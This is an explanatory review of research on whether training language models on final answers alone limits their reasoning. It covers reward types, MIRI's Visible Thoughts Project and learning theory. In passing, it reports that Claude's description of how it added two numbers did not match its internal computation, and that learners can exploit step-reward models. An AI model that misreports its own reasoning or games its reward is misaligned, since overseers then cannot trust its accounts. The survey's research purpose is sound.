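# Does training language models only on final answers limit their internal reasoning and planning?

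## The hypothesis and the training methods it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. According to one hypothesis, this training limits how well the models reason and plan.

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that training shows language models correct answers, or rewards them for giving correct answers, but does too little to teach the reasoning that leads to them. The second is that models have too often lacked the conditions under which a learner might work out how to reason even when only its answers are judged. These conditions are room to write down steps, tasks of graded difficulty, informative feedback and enough initial skill to succeed occasionally. *General Reasoning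 Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues for a version of both parts. It attributes the problem to text that omits the reasoning steps, and proposes reinforcement learning from the start on gradually harder synthetic tasks.

Either complaint could be right without the other. If models learn to reason well from right-or-wrong feedback once the tasks are suitable, then the problem was the training conditions rather than the feedback.

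### From next-token prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

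The first stage of training, pretraining, uses the same predictions. At each position in a text, the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a loss of −log p. If the next word is "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, while 0.9 would have given only 0.11. The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. Whatever the model predicted, it gets the correct token as input for the next position, which is called teacher forcing. The model therefore practises continuing correct text but gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

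Supervised fine-tuning trains the pretrained model with the same loss, but on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule rates them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model summing the primes below 20. A short program finds the final number in the response, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match, regardless of how the response reached that number.

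That response may well contain a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. But each written token becomes input to later passes, so the model can compute a partial result, write it down and build on it.

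### Four ways to teach 37 × 48

The product is 1776. The table shows the training material a model would get for this problem under each of four training signals. For the two kinds of reward, the example is an attempt with a mistake in its first line.

| Training signal | What the learner gets | What the feedback covers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | "37 × 48 =" with the target "1776" | The digits of the answer, which the model must output at once |
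| Worked-step training | "37 × 48 =" with the target "37 × 8 = 296; 37 × 40 = 1480; 296 + 1480 = 1776" | Every token of the working and the answer |
| Outcome reward | Its own attempt, "37 × 8 = 286; 37 × 40 = 1480; 286 + 1480 = 1766", and the score 0 | The final number only |
| Step reward | The same attempt, with the marks wrong, right, right | Each line separately |

In answer-only training on 37 × 48, the partial products 296 and 1480 appear nowhere, but the network still has to do something equivalent to computing them. In digit-by-digit multiplication, the units give 7 × 8 = 56, which leaves 6 and carries 5. The tens give 7 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 5 = 57, which leaves 7 and carries 5, and the rest is 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. None of these quantities is in the training data, and the only signal that they are useful is the error on the four digits of the answer. Worked-step training supplies such quantities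 as text, and teacher forcing guarantees that the correct 296 is in the context when the model learns to write the sum. But ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning treats it as one long sequence to imitate, as *DAIS* (2026) points out. Nothing marks 296 as a number on which the last line depends.

With outcome reward, the attempt in the table scores 0, so its correct second line is penalized too. If the model instead makes two slips, 37 × 8 = 286 and 37 × 40 = 1490, they cancel, the total is 1776, and the attempt scores 1. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) identifies giving full marks to flawed reasoning as a key limitation of outcome reward. Over many attempts the problem shrinks, because correct lines lead to correct totals more often than errors do. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are reliable and hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, but they don't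 directly show which steps helped. Step rewards do, but they usually come from a trained model, which can be biased and which the learner can exploit.

Step rewards also have a limit that matters for planning. Lambert notes that the labels tend to record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily mean it is on the right path. For example, "37 + 48 = 85" is true but does not help with the multiplication.

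Pretraining on finished text belongs in its own category, although it is often loosely called "training on answers", as are several of these practices. The web contains invoices that give only a total and school pages that set out long multiplication in full. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) imitates this mixture by training small models from scratch on multiplication. Some training examples include the whole written procedure, and the rest give only the question and answer. When about a quarter of the pretraining examples included the procedure, subsequent reinforcement learning on five-digit numbers quickly raised accuracy and made responses longer. Across the settings tested, this improvement depended on the model having gained some skill before reinforcement learning began.

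The model needs some starting skill because the update compares its attempts. If its attempts at 37 × 48 all fail or all succeed, they get the same score, and there is no better attempt to favour. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in controlled experiments. When tasks were slightly harder than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, by up to 42%. There were no such gains on tasks that pretraining already covered or that were far beyond it.

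### Hidden reasoning, written reasoning and planning

Language models do some multi-step computation without writing out the steps. This hidden reasoning takes place in the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer during a forward pass. *A Geometric Calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes an example. To find the month six months after August, the open model Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in a single forward pass.

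A model's written account of such a computation can be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to find its own way to do it internally.

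So evidence about silent reasoning need not apply to written reasoning, or vice versa. If a model fails after answer-only training, that is evidence about what it can learn to do silently, and the same model might succeed easily with ten lines of scratch work. Nor does a good chain of thought show that the network could do the work without it. Some results don't fit neatly into either category. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that models trained to deliberate at length could skip the deliberation and do as well or better in pass@k, provided that k, the number of attempts, was large enough. The models still wrote out solutions, which may have included reasoning steps, so this is not clear evidence of hidden reasoning.

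*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an agent's planning task as producing a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a state satisfying a given goal. This definition covers execution as well as the choice of actions. In a narrower sense, planning means choosing an early step because of what later steps will require, and high-level planning means choosing the subgoals and the overall approach. Someone who computes 37 × 48 as 37 × 50 − 37 × 2 = 1850 − 74, because 48 is nearly 50, has chosen a different plan from the one in the table, while getting 1850 right is part of execution.

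In Men and colleagues' simulated worlds, training models on individual skills did not by itself enable them to combine those skills over long tasks, though adding a small number of long examples helped a great deal. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models to find routes through graphs. On the deeper graphs, the models failed to discover a strategy from final answers alone, but they learned to carry one out once the training text spelled out the path backwards from the target.

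Large models show a hint of the same split. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared ordinary models with "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21 to 55% of the thinking models' responses, compared with 3 to 15% of the ordinary models' responses. On two standard benchmarks, planning was nearly as common in the ordinary models as in the thinking ones. These figures measure how often planning appears in the text, so they don't show whether the plans got better.

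### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published an early statement of the idea in November 2021. Its Visible Thoughts Project aimed to train language models on both a piece of writing and the thinking behind it. MIRI hypothesized that this would make models more understandable and "perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal".

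MIRI chose text adventure games, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" replies with the next piece of story. Language models could already play the dungeon master with modest success. MIRI wanted transcripts in which a human author also wrote down the dungeon master's thoughts. In its sample, the player's character hears a shout at a magical academy. The thoughts establish that a fire mage named Morven is shouting at a zombie, and that the character's roommate will recognise the voice but not know about the zombie. The roommate then worries aloud that Morven may burn the place down. Other thoughts concerned the storytelling, such as where the tension lay or what the player was probably wondering. MIRI insisted that the thoughts help construct the story rather than be explanations added afterwards.

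A full transcript would have about 1,000 steps, each with some 250 words of thoughts, and run to around 300,000 words in all. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write one. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten transcripts and $1 million for a further hundred. It then planned to apply worked-step training to fiction by retraining a model such as GPT-3 to predict the thoughts from the story so far, and the next passage from the story plus the thoughts. MIRI would have counted the project a success if an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict where the story was going, or if editing the thoughts changed the story in a controllable way.

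Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement and was then MIRI's executive director, thought it plausible that such training would advance capabilities. He thought the advances might first appear as more coherent plots, better-sustained tension and a more consistent fictional world. Because of this possibility, MIRI first tried the project in private, in mid-2021. It went public when the work proved slow and others had begun to publish related results.

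The project did not get far enough to test its hypothesis. By March 2023 MIRI was offering new authors $10 a step in place of the large prizes, and it stopped recruiting authors that October, according to its guide for authors. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. MIRI had hoped to build the dataset and to find someone who could run an organisation to produce it, but neither had worked out, and the field had moved on.

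Other researchers had meanwhile found cheaper sources of written thoughts. *CARF* (2026) begins its history with work in 2022 showing that models did better on multi-step problems when they generated intermediate reasoning. It then describes training on reasoning that models had produced themselves, and finally copying the reasoning of larger models into smaller ones. According to *Quiet-STaR* (2024), self-generated reasoning is appealing because human annotation is expensive, hard to scale, and offers no clear path to solving problems that the annotators cannot solve. Lambert traces several methods that used correct answers as the signal for improving a model's reasoning, up to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the first models to succeed with this kind of training at scale.

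Models with visible thoughts did arrive, so Soares's guess about capabilities looks good. But the decisive ingredients were room to write out reasoning and a reward for the right answer, rather than a library of human thoughts. This counts against the view that rewarding answers is the whole problem. The history fits the claim about conditions better. Lambert cites signs that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a model needs considerable ability before the method can work.

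### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A theorem can establish how many training examples a defined class of learners needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. This number is called sample complexity, and a theorem can also show that worked steps lower it. Such a result applies to every learner in the class, including ones nobody has built. It cannot establish whether school mathematics or software engineering resembles the tasks in the proof, and a bound on the hardest cases may be a poor guide to ordinary ones.

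In a controlled experiment, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*). Answer-only training gave less than 1% accuracy, and a larger network did no better. A two-layer network reached 100% when training began with written steps and gradually removed them. Since that network ended up multiplying without written steps, lack of capacity cannot explain the failure. The actual cause is less clear. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning how distant digits depend on one another. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance comes from writing the problem as a one-dimensional string, and that 321 parameters are enough when the digits' products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid. Bai and colleagues'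 experiment shows that the training made the difference for this network and this format, but not that the same obstacle exists in other formats or in a model already trained on much of the internet.

Inspecting the inside of a trained model can reveal steps that its answers don't show. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's researchers can find an internal representation of Texas, replace it with California, and watch the answer change from Austin to Sacramento. This is good causal evidence for an intermediate step. But the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and takes hours of human work on prompts of a few dozen words, so failing to find planning is only weak evidence that there is none. When researchers do find planning, they still don't know which part of the training produced it.

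Training studies of large models address the practical question most directly, since they can show that a particular training method raises a particular score. But Men and colleagues object that internet training data is opaque and beyond the experimenter's control, so it is unclear whether a model gained an ability in later training or already had it after pretraining. The score can also mislead, because a model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes will solve more problems even if it chooses the same plans as before.

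## Theory: learning from answers compared with learning from worked steps

Bai and colleagues' two-layer network could multiply without writing out the steps, but training on answers alone never taught it to. To explain such failures, a theory has to distinguish what a network can compute from what it can learn. Learning can fail because the examples contain too little information to identify the right procedure, or because finding the procedure takes an impractical amount of computation even when the examples contain enough.

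### What a transformer can compute in one forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. At each position in the text, a layer gathers information from earlier positions, a process called attention, and then transforms that information. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer question gives the transformer more positions to process in parallel but no more layers for sequential steps.

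Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant however long the input grows. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority on any number of inputs. Such a circuit can reproduce a transformer's forward pass if the transformer stores its internal numbers with limited precision. The class NC1 includes all of TC0. Its circuits use gates with two inputs each, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but this was still unproven as of August 2026.

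Suppose five cups stand in a row and a long list of swaps rearranges them. Finding where the leftmost cup ends up is among the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that a constant-depth circuit for it could be adapted to solve every other problem in the class. If, as conjectured, some problems in NC1 have no such circuit, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem for lists of every length without writing intermediate steps. A transformer that can write them can record the new order of the cups after each swap. Each step is easy because it needs only the latest order and one swap, and a thousand swaps take a thousand steps.

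According to Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that writing out steps lets transformers of constant size do basic arithmetic tasks that they cannot do directly, because the steps raise the model's "effective depth".

A simple next-token rule can carry out complex computations if it writes out its steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of next-token rules that can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for a given number of steps. Each token records the machine's internal state, the symbol it has just written on its tape and the direction in which it moved. To produce the next token, the rule adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, then looks back for the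 last symbol written there. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that even a single artificial neuron, run repeatedly on its own output, can simulate feedforward circuits with polynomial overhead.

The depth limit doesn't depend on whether training showed answers or reasoning. It still applies to a model trained on perfect solutions if the model must answer at once, while a model trained only on answers has the capacity to get past it once allowed to write out steps, though it may not have learned how to use them. The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded length, so a deep enough model might well track twenty swaps without writing anything out. Multiplying two numbers is a TC0 problem, so the limit can't explain what happened to Bai and colleagues' networks.

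### How many examples a learner needs

Most recent theory on this point uses a model that Joshi and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They reduce a language model to a next-token generator, a function f that takes a string of tokens x and returns one more token. Write f̄(x) for the string x with f(x) added at the end. Then, for a chain of thought of length T:

- chain(x) = f̄(f̄(… f̄(x) …)), with f̄ applied T times
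- answer(x) = the last token of chain(x)

The same generator f produces every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token. The learner is given a class F of possible generators, one of which produced all the training data. In answer-only training, it gets pairs of a prompt x and answer(x), and in worked-step training, it gets x and the whole chain. In both cases, it must predict the final answers to new prompts with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

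The number of examples this takes (the sample complexity) depends on how flexible the class F is. When tokens are 0 or 1, flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which F can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, rules of the form "output 1 above some cut-off" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either output but can't give 1 to a lower number and 0 to a higher one. For predicting a single token, the sample complexity is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension.

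Joshi and colleagues showed that for chains of length T, d becomes at most d × T for answer-only training and d × log T for worked-step training, apart from constants and a factor that depends on ε. A worked example of length T amounts to T ordinary next-token examples, because it supplies the correct text before each token. With m worked examples, the learner only has to consider how f behaves on mT known strings. Without the steps, it has to allow for about 2^T strings that f might have written for each prompt. The effective complexity grows with the logarithm of these counts, which gives a factor of T for answer-only training and log T for worked-step training.

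In April 2026, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran settled most of the remaining questions in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They proved that sample complexity does not depend on T when the learner sees worked steps. When it sees only answers, sample complexity can grow at almost any rate from constant to linear in T. For any rate that never decreases and is subadditive (its value for a joined chain is at most the sum of its values for the two parts), they constructed a class whose sample complexity grows at that rate to within a factor of two. They also proved that no single measure of a class, used as VC dimension is, can identify and bound all the cases in which growth is slower than linear.

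In their example of linear growth, each function in the class has an infinite string of bits. If the prompt matches the start of that string, the function returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the string begins with three zeros and T is 3. Starting from the prompt 0, the third new token is bit 4 of the string. Starting from 00 it is bit 5, and from 000 it is bit 6. Those bits could be anything, so knowing the answer to one prompt doesn't help the learner predict the other two. But the worked example for 000 consists of bits 4, 5 and 6, which are the answers to all three prompts. With T = 100, one worked example can replace 100 answers.

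The table uses a VC dimension of 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It sets all constant factors to 1, so only comparisons between its entries are meaningful.

| Training data | Effective complexity | Examples for T = 100 | Examples for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, linear growth | 10 × T | 10,030 | 1,000,030 |
| Answers only, square-root growth | 10 × √T | 1,030 | 10,030 |
| Worked steps | 10 | 130 | 130 |

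The last row uses a sharper bound than Hanneke and colleagues had. Their bound included another measure of the class, the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2,048 when the VC dimension is 10. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed that factor in July and proved that learning to reproduce a whole chain without error takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning to predict one token. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also gives bounds that don't depend on T, for learners that receive examples one at a time and are judged by how many mistakes they make. Those bounds use a different measure of complexity, which is infinite even for the cut-off rules above.

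Li's learning method is impractically slow because, for every new question, it builds a graph of all the chains the class could generate. In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same rate for binary tokens with a simple method. It trains several generators on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. For T = 100 and δ = 0.05, twelve generators are enough. A single generator that fits all the training chains can still need a factor of log T more examples, since one mistake at any step makes the whole chain wrong. Voting helps because different generators tend to make mistakes at different steps.

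Worked steps can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but it is unclear how far this applies to neural networks. In the bit-string class, the steps are stored facts, and a worked example is better mainly because it contains more of them. Joshi and colleagues also proved a bound for answer-only training that doesn't grow with T, provided the class is finite. The bound is 2(log |F| + log(1/δ))/ε, where |F| is the number of functions in the class. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so about 220 million question-answer pairs suffice for 90% accuracy, no matter how long the hidden chain is. That is a lot of examples for a small network, and worked steps might need far fewer, but the bound does show that a long chain of reasoning does not by itself make answers uninformative.

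The results so far assume that f always returns the same token for the same text, whereas language models usually pick tokens at random from a distribution. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, August 2026) extends the theory to randomly chosen tokens. A worked example then gives only one random draw at each step, and small errors in the step probabilities add up along the chain. Learning the single-step probabilities to within ε/T is enough to predict the final token's probability to within ε, and some classes need roughly that precision. The number of examples needed can therefore depend on length again, even with worked steps. Training on answers alone can require about T/ε times as many examples as training on worked steps, but never many more than that if the worked-step learner has to meet a somewhat stricter accuracy target.

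Doron-Arad and colleagues' more natural example shows a smaller gap. A logistic generator uses a weighted sum of the last d tokens to compute a probability for the next one. For chains of d² steps, learning takes about d/ε worked examples or d²/ε answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a memory of 100 tokens and chains of 10,000 steps, learning from answers takes about 100 times as many examples, rather than 10,000 times as many. They also found that for a finite class F, a learner given n examples can reach an expected error of log(|F| + 1)/n, whether it learns from answers or worked steps.

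### How much computation learning takes

Although 220 million answers are enough, they don't help if nobody can find the weights that fit them. The standard example of this problem is parity. In Kim and Suzuki's version, the input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits at certain positions. The learner does not know which positions count.

Take eight bits, and suppose that positions 1, 3, 6 and 8 count. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, the relevant bits are +1, −1, −1 and −1, so the answer is −1. A tree of pairwise products gives the same result in three steps, which we can number as if they were extra bits:

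- x₉ = x₁ × x₃ = (+1) × (−1) = −1
- x₁₀ = x₆ × x₈ = (−1) × (−1) = +1
- x₁₁ = x₉ × x₁₀ = (−1) × (+1) = −1

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which each update follows the gradient, a measure of how a small change in each weight would affect the average error. For parity, answers alone give this method almost no information about which positions matter. Suppose the learner has found positions 1, 3 and 6 and is missing only position 8. Its predictions are right on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than guessing. Any two different sets of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a nearly correct set does no better than any other wrong set. There are only 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, but about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 out of 64.

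Kim and Suzuki turned this into a theorem. They assume that the number of relevant positions grows in proportion to the number of bits, d, and that the gradient may contain small, worst-case errors. If the number of examples is exponential in d, no method that uses a polynomial number of such gradients does noticeably better than always outputting 0. This is because there are so many possible sets of positions that the gradient barely depends on which one is correct, and a tiny error can hide the difference.

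With worked steps, the gradient is informative from the first update. The learner sees the value of x₉ in every example. If it multiplies x₉ by the product of bits 1 and 3 and averages over many examples, the result is exactly 1, while the same calculation for any of the other 27 pairs of input bits gives a result close to 0. Because of this difference, the gradient update increases the weights on positions 1 and 3. Teacher forcing supplies the correct x₉ and x₁₀ when the model learns x₁₁, so the model can learn all the products together. Kim and Suzuki proved that slightly more than d² examples, up to a constant, are enough for a one-layer transformer to learn any such parity in a single update.

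They also proved a result for training without teacher forcing, where the model must use the products it computed earlier. The model learns the tree one level at a time, so 32 relevant positions take five updates. This requires a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry information. The training data still contain the correct value of every product, so the model is not learning from final answers alone.

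In experiments with 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples, an answer-only model did no better than a constant guess, even with several layers. The model ran repeatedly on its own output, once for each product in the tree, so it had as many steps as the worked solution. Those steps were not enough without training on what they should contain. A model trained on the correct products but without teacher forcing or the filter also failed, because mistakes low in the tree led to errors in the products above them. Models trained with either teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem.

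Part of this success comes from the model's design. Kim and Suzuki fixed the part of the network that turns two bits into their product, so the model only had to learn which bits to attend to. The theorem also guarantees a dramatic gap only with an exponential number of examples. With d^12 examples, it guarantees only that answer-only learning needs more than about d^(1/4) updates, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is ten updates when d is 10,000. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Transformers can represent parity, and the paper's upper bound on the error grows linearly with input length when the model writes steps and exponentially when it does not. But an upper bound can't show that answer-only learning must fail, and this one assumes an idealized learner that finds especially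 stable solutions.

More importantly, parity is easy to learn from answers. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be 1 for positions that count and 0 for the rest. Each example is then an equation in which the sum of s over the positions where the input is 1 is odd if the answer is 1 and even if it is 0. With three bits, suppose the input 110 gives 1, 011 gives 1 and 100 gives 1. The last example means that s₁ = 1. The first then requires s₂ = 0, and the second requires s₃ = 1, so positions 1 and 3 count. The elimination method taught in school algebra solves the general case with a number of examples proportional to d and about d³ operations. For 64 bits, that is roughly 260,000 operations, which a laptop does in an instant.

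So the answers contain enough information to learn parity, and the barrier lies in the learning method. Kim and Suzuki acknowledge this, and explain that their theorem covers models that process each example separately and learn only from the averaged gradient, whereas elimination combines examples. They add that, because elimination is efficient, earlier work implies that neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can also learn parity in polynomial time. The claim that answer-only training can't teach a model parity is therefore too strong. The theorem rules out only a particular way of learning, though it is quite close to the usual one.

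For some other problems, including some from cryptography, changing the method would not help. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt their own messages, and so produce as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as they like. If a fast learning algorithm could generalize from those pairs, it could be used to decrypt other people's messages. Yet someone with the private key can decrypt them quickly. So if the encryption is secure, some functions are easy to compute, but no fast algorithm can learn them from examples of inputs and answers.

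Joshi and colleagues applied this argument to a simple generator that takes a weighted sum of the last d bits and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Over enough steps, such generators can imitate the circuits that make cryptographic functions hard to learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than chance at learning them from answers alone, although about d² answers contain enough information to do so, ignoring factors for accuracy and confidence. When the steps are available, each token provides a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved a similar gap for their logistic generators, assuming that parity is hard to learn when some of the answers are wrong, since simple elimination no longer works with such errors.

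These assumptions could turn out to be false, even if they are widely accepted. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that many other hardness results relied on. The algorithm in the proof still takes more than polynomial time, and Joshi and colleagues rely on other assumptions, so their result stands.

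Ordinary reasoning problems may not resemble the ones in the hardness theorems. Cryptographers choose functions because partial knowledge of the key reveals nothing. By contrast, a student who half understands long multiplication gets some digits right, and gets some easy products entirely right. None of the hardness theorems covers a learner that starts with a curriculum of easy cases. They show that correct answers can be useless to a fast learner under bad conditions, but the hypothesis needs a stronger result.

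### When correct steps come from different sources

The favourable results for worked steps also rely on the restrictive assumption that every example follows the same procedure. In practice, one author might work out 37 × 48 from partial products and another from 37 × 50 − 37 × 2. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when several sources give the same correct answers by different correct steps. Learning can become computationally hard again with as few as two sources, even for threshold generators that are easy to learn from either source alone.

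In one of their settings, the question determines which of several sources answers it, and each training example is labeled with its source. The learner can fit a separate generator to each source, but each generator is reliable only on the kind of question its source answered, and new questions come without labels. When no fast method can work out which source a question belongs to, the learner may do no better than chance. The proof assumes either that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard for quantum computers, or that a certain kind of simple pseudorandom generator exists.

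Joshi, Magen and colleagues compare this with MathInstruct, a training collection that combines 13 sets of worked solutions. Similar questions may come with an explanation in words or with a computer program, depending on the set. Their theorem shows that checking every step for correctness does not guarantee useful training data. The hard cases are again cryptographic constructions, so the theorem does not show that MathInstruct itself is hard to learn from.

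They also found three ways around the problem. A learner allowed to give two answers can run both generators, and one will usually be right. A small set of examples filtered to a single style can be enough for fast learning where a much larger unfiltered mixture is not, which gives some theoretical support to the common practice of rewriting solutions into one format before training. A learner that can choose which questions to ask each source can reach any accuracy with a fixed number of worked examples from each.

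All of these guarantees also require that each next step be easy to learn from the text before it. Without some such condition, they can fail. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a class in which the answer is trivial to learn when T is even but not learnable when T is odd, with or without worked steps. Parity meets the condition because each step multiplies two earlier numbers. Planning problems may often not meet it, because the right first move on a route depends on what lies at the far end, and a solution that lists the moves in order leaves out the search that found them. This fits the result in *The Depth Ceiling*, where models learned to find routes once the training text worked backwards from the target. For a planning problem, then, worked steps make learning easier only if they show how each move was chosen.

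## Theory: rewarding the answer compared with rewarding each step

Worked-step training requires someone to supply the steps, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own, and a single score at the end may be the only feedback on all of them. Researchers call working out how much each step contributed the credit-assignment problem. It also arises well outside AI. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a semiconductor wafer that fails its final test after a hundred fabrication steps, any of which might have caused the defect.

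A learner can often assign credit by comparing attempts. Suppose a task has two steps. The learner chooses A or B, then C or D, and the total reward is the sum of an unknown reward for each choice. A then C earns 0.5, B then C earns 0.3, and A then D earns 0.4. So A is worth 0.2 more than B, and C is worth 0.1 more than D. The learner can work out that B then D would earn 0.2, although it has never tried that combination or seen the reward for a single step. It can't tell whether A earns 0.4 and C 0.1, or A 0.3 and C 0.2, but it doesn't need to in order to choose well.

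### When totals are nearly as good as step rewards

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) extended this kind of reasoning to tasks with H steps. A policy is a rule for choosing each next step, and a language model's policy consists of its next-token probabilities. The learner has a fixed collection of n attempts by a reference policy. At each step, the policy is in a state s and takes an action a, which earns a reward r(s, a), but the data include only the total reward for each attempt. The learner searches a set of K candidate reward functions for the one whose sums best match these totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, after which it can apply any method designed for step rewards.

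The danger is that the fitted rewards match the recorded attempts but misjudge a new policy that behaves differently. The size of this danger depends on how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. Jia and colleagues measure coverage with a number C:

- C = the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of (how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action) ÷ (how often the reference policy does)

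If the new policy takes some step ten times as often as the reference policy, C is at least 10. If it takes a step the reference policy never takes, C is infinite.

This definition compares individual steps, not whole attempts, and the results can differ greatly. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two possible actions each, where the state is just the step number. The reference policy chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. The new policy takes each of those actions twice as often as the reference policy, so C is 2. But the new policy produces the same sequence of 20 actions every time, while the reference policy produces it on average once in 1,048,576 attempts, so a guarantee that depended on covering whole attempts would be useless here.

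With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, Jia and colleagues' bound on the error in a policy's estimated value is:

- error ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

The value is the policy's expected total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an error of ε, the learner needs about H³ × C × log(K/δ)/ε² attempts. In the worst case, even a learner with step rewards needs about C/ε² attempts. Learning from outcome rewards is thus no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors" in H. Those factors can still be large. Under this bound, a task ten times as long could need a thousand times as many attempts.

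The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might be too high for early steps and too low for late ones, and still give the right totals. But among recorded attempts that pass through the same state halfway, the early and late errors vary independently, because what happens before that state has no further influence on what happens after it. If the early errors varied much, the late ones could not reliably cancel them, and some totals would be wrong. So if the totals fit well, then among attempts that pass through any state the reference policy often visits, the error before that state must be nearly constant, and so must the error after it. The new policy can reach the remaining, badly fitted states at most C times as often as the reference policy did. Repeating the argument for every step multiplies the bound on the squared error by H³, and therefore the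 bound on the error itself by H^(3/2).

Some of this data requirement is unavoidable. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) considered tasks in which each step earns up to 1 and the total can reach H. They proved that getting within ε of the best total can take on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, even when C is at most 2 and every action has a predictable effect. They also gave a method that achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. If ε is a fixed percentage of the maximum total, a task ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

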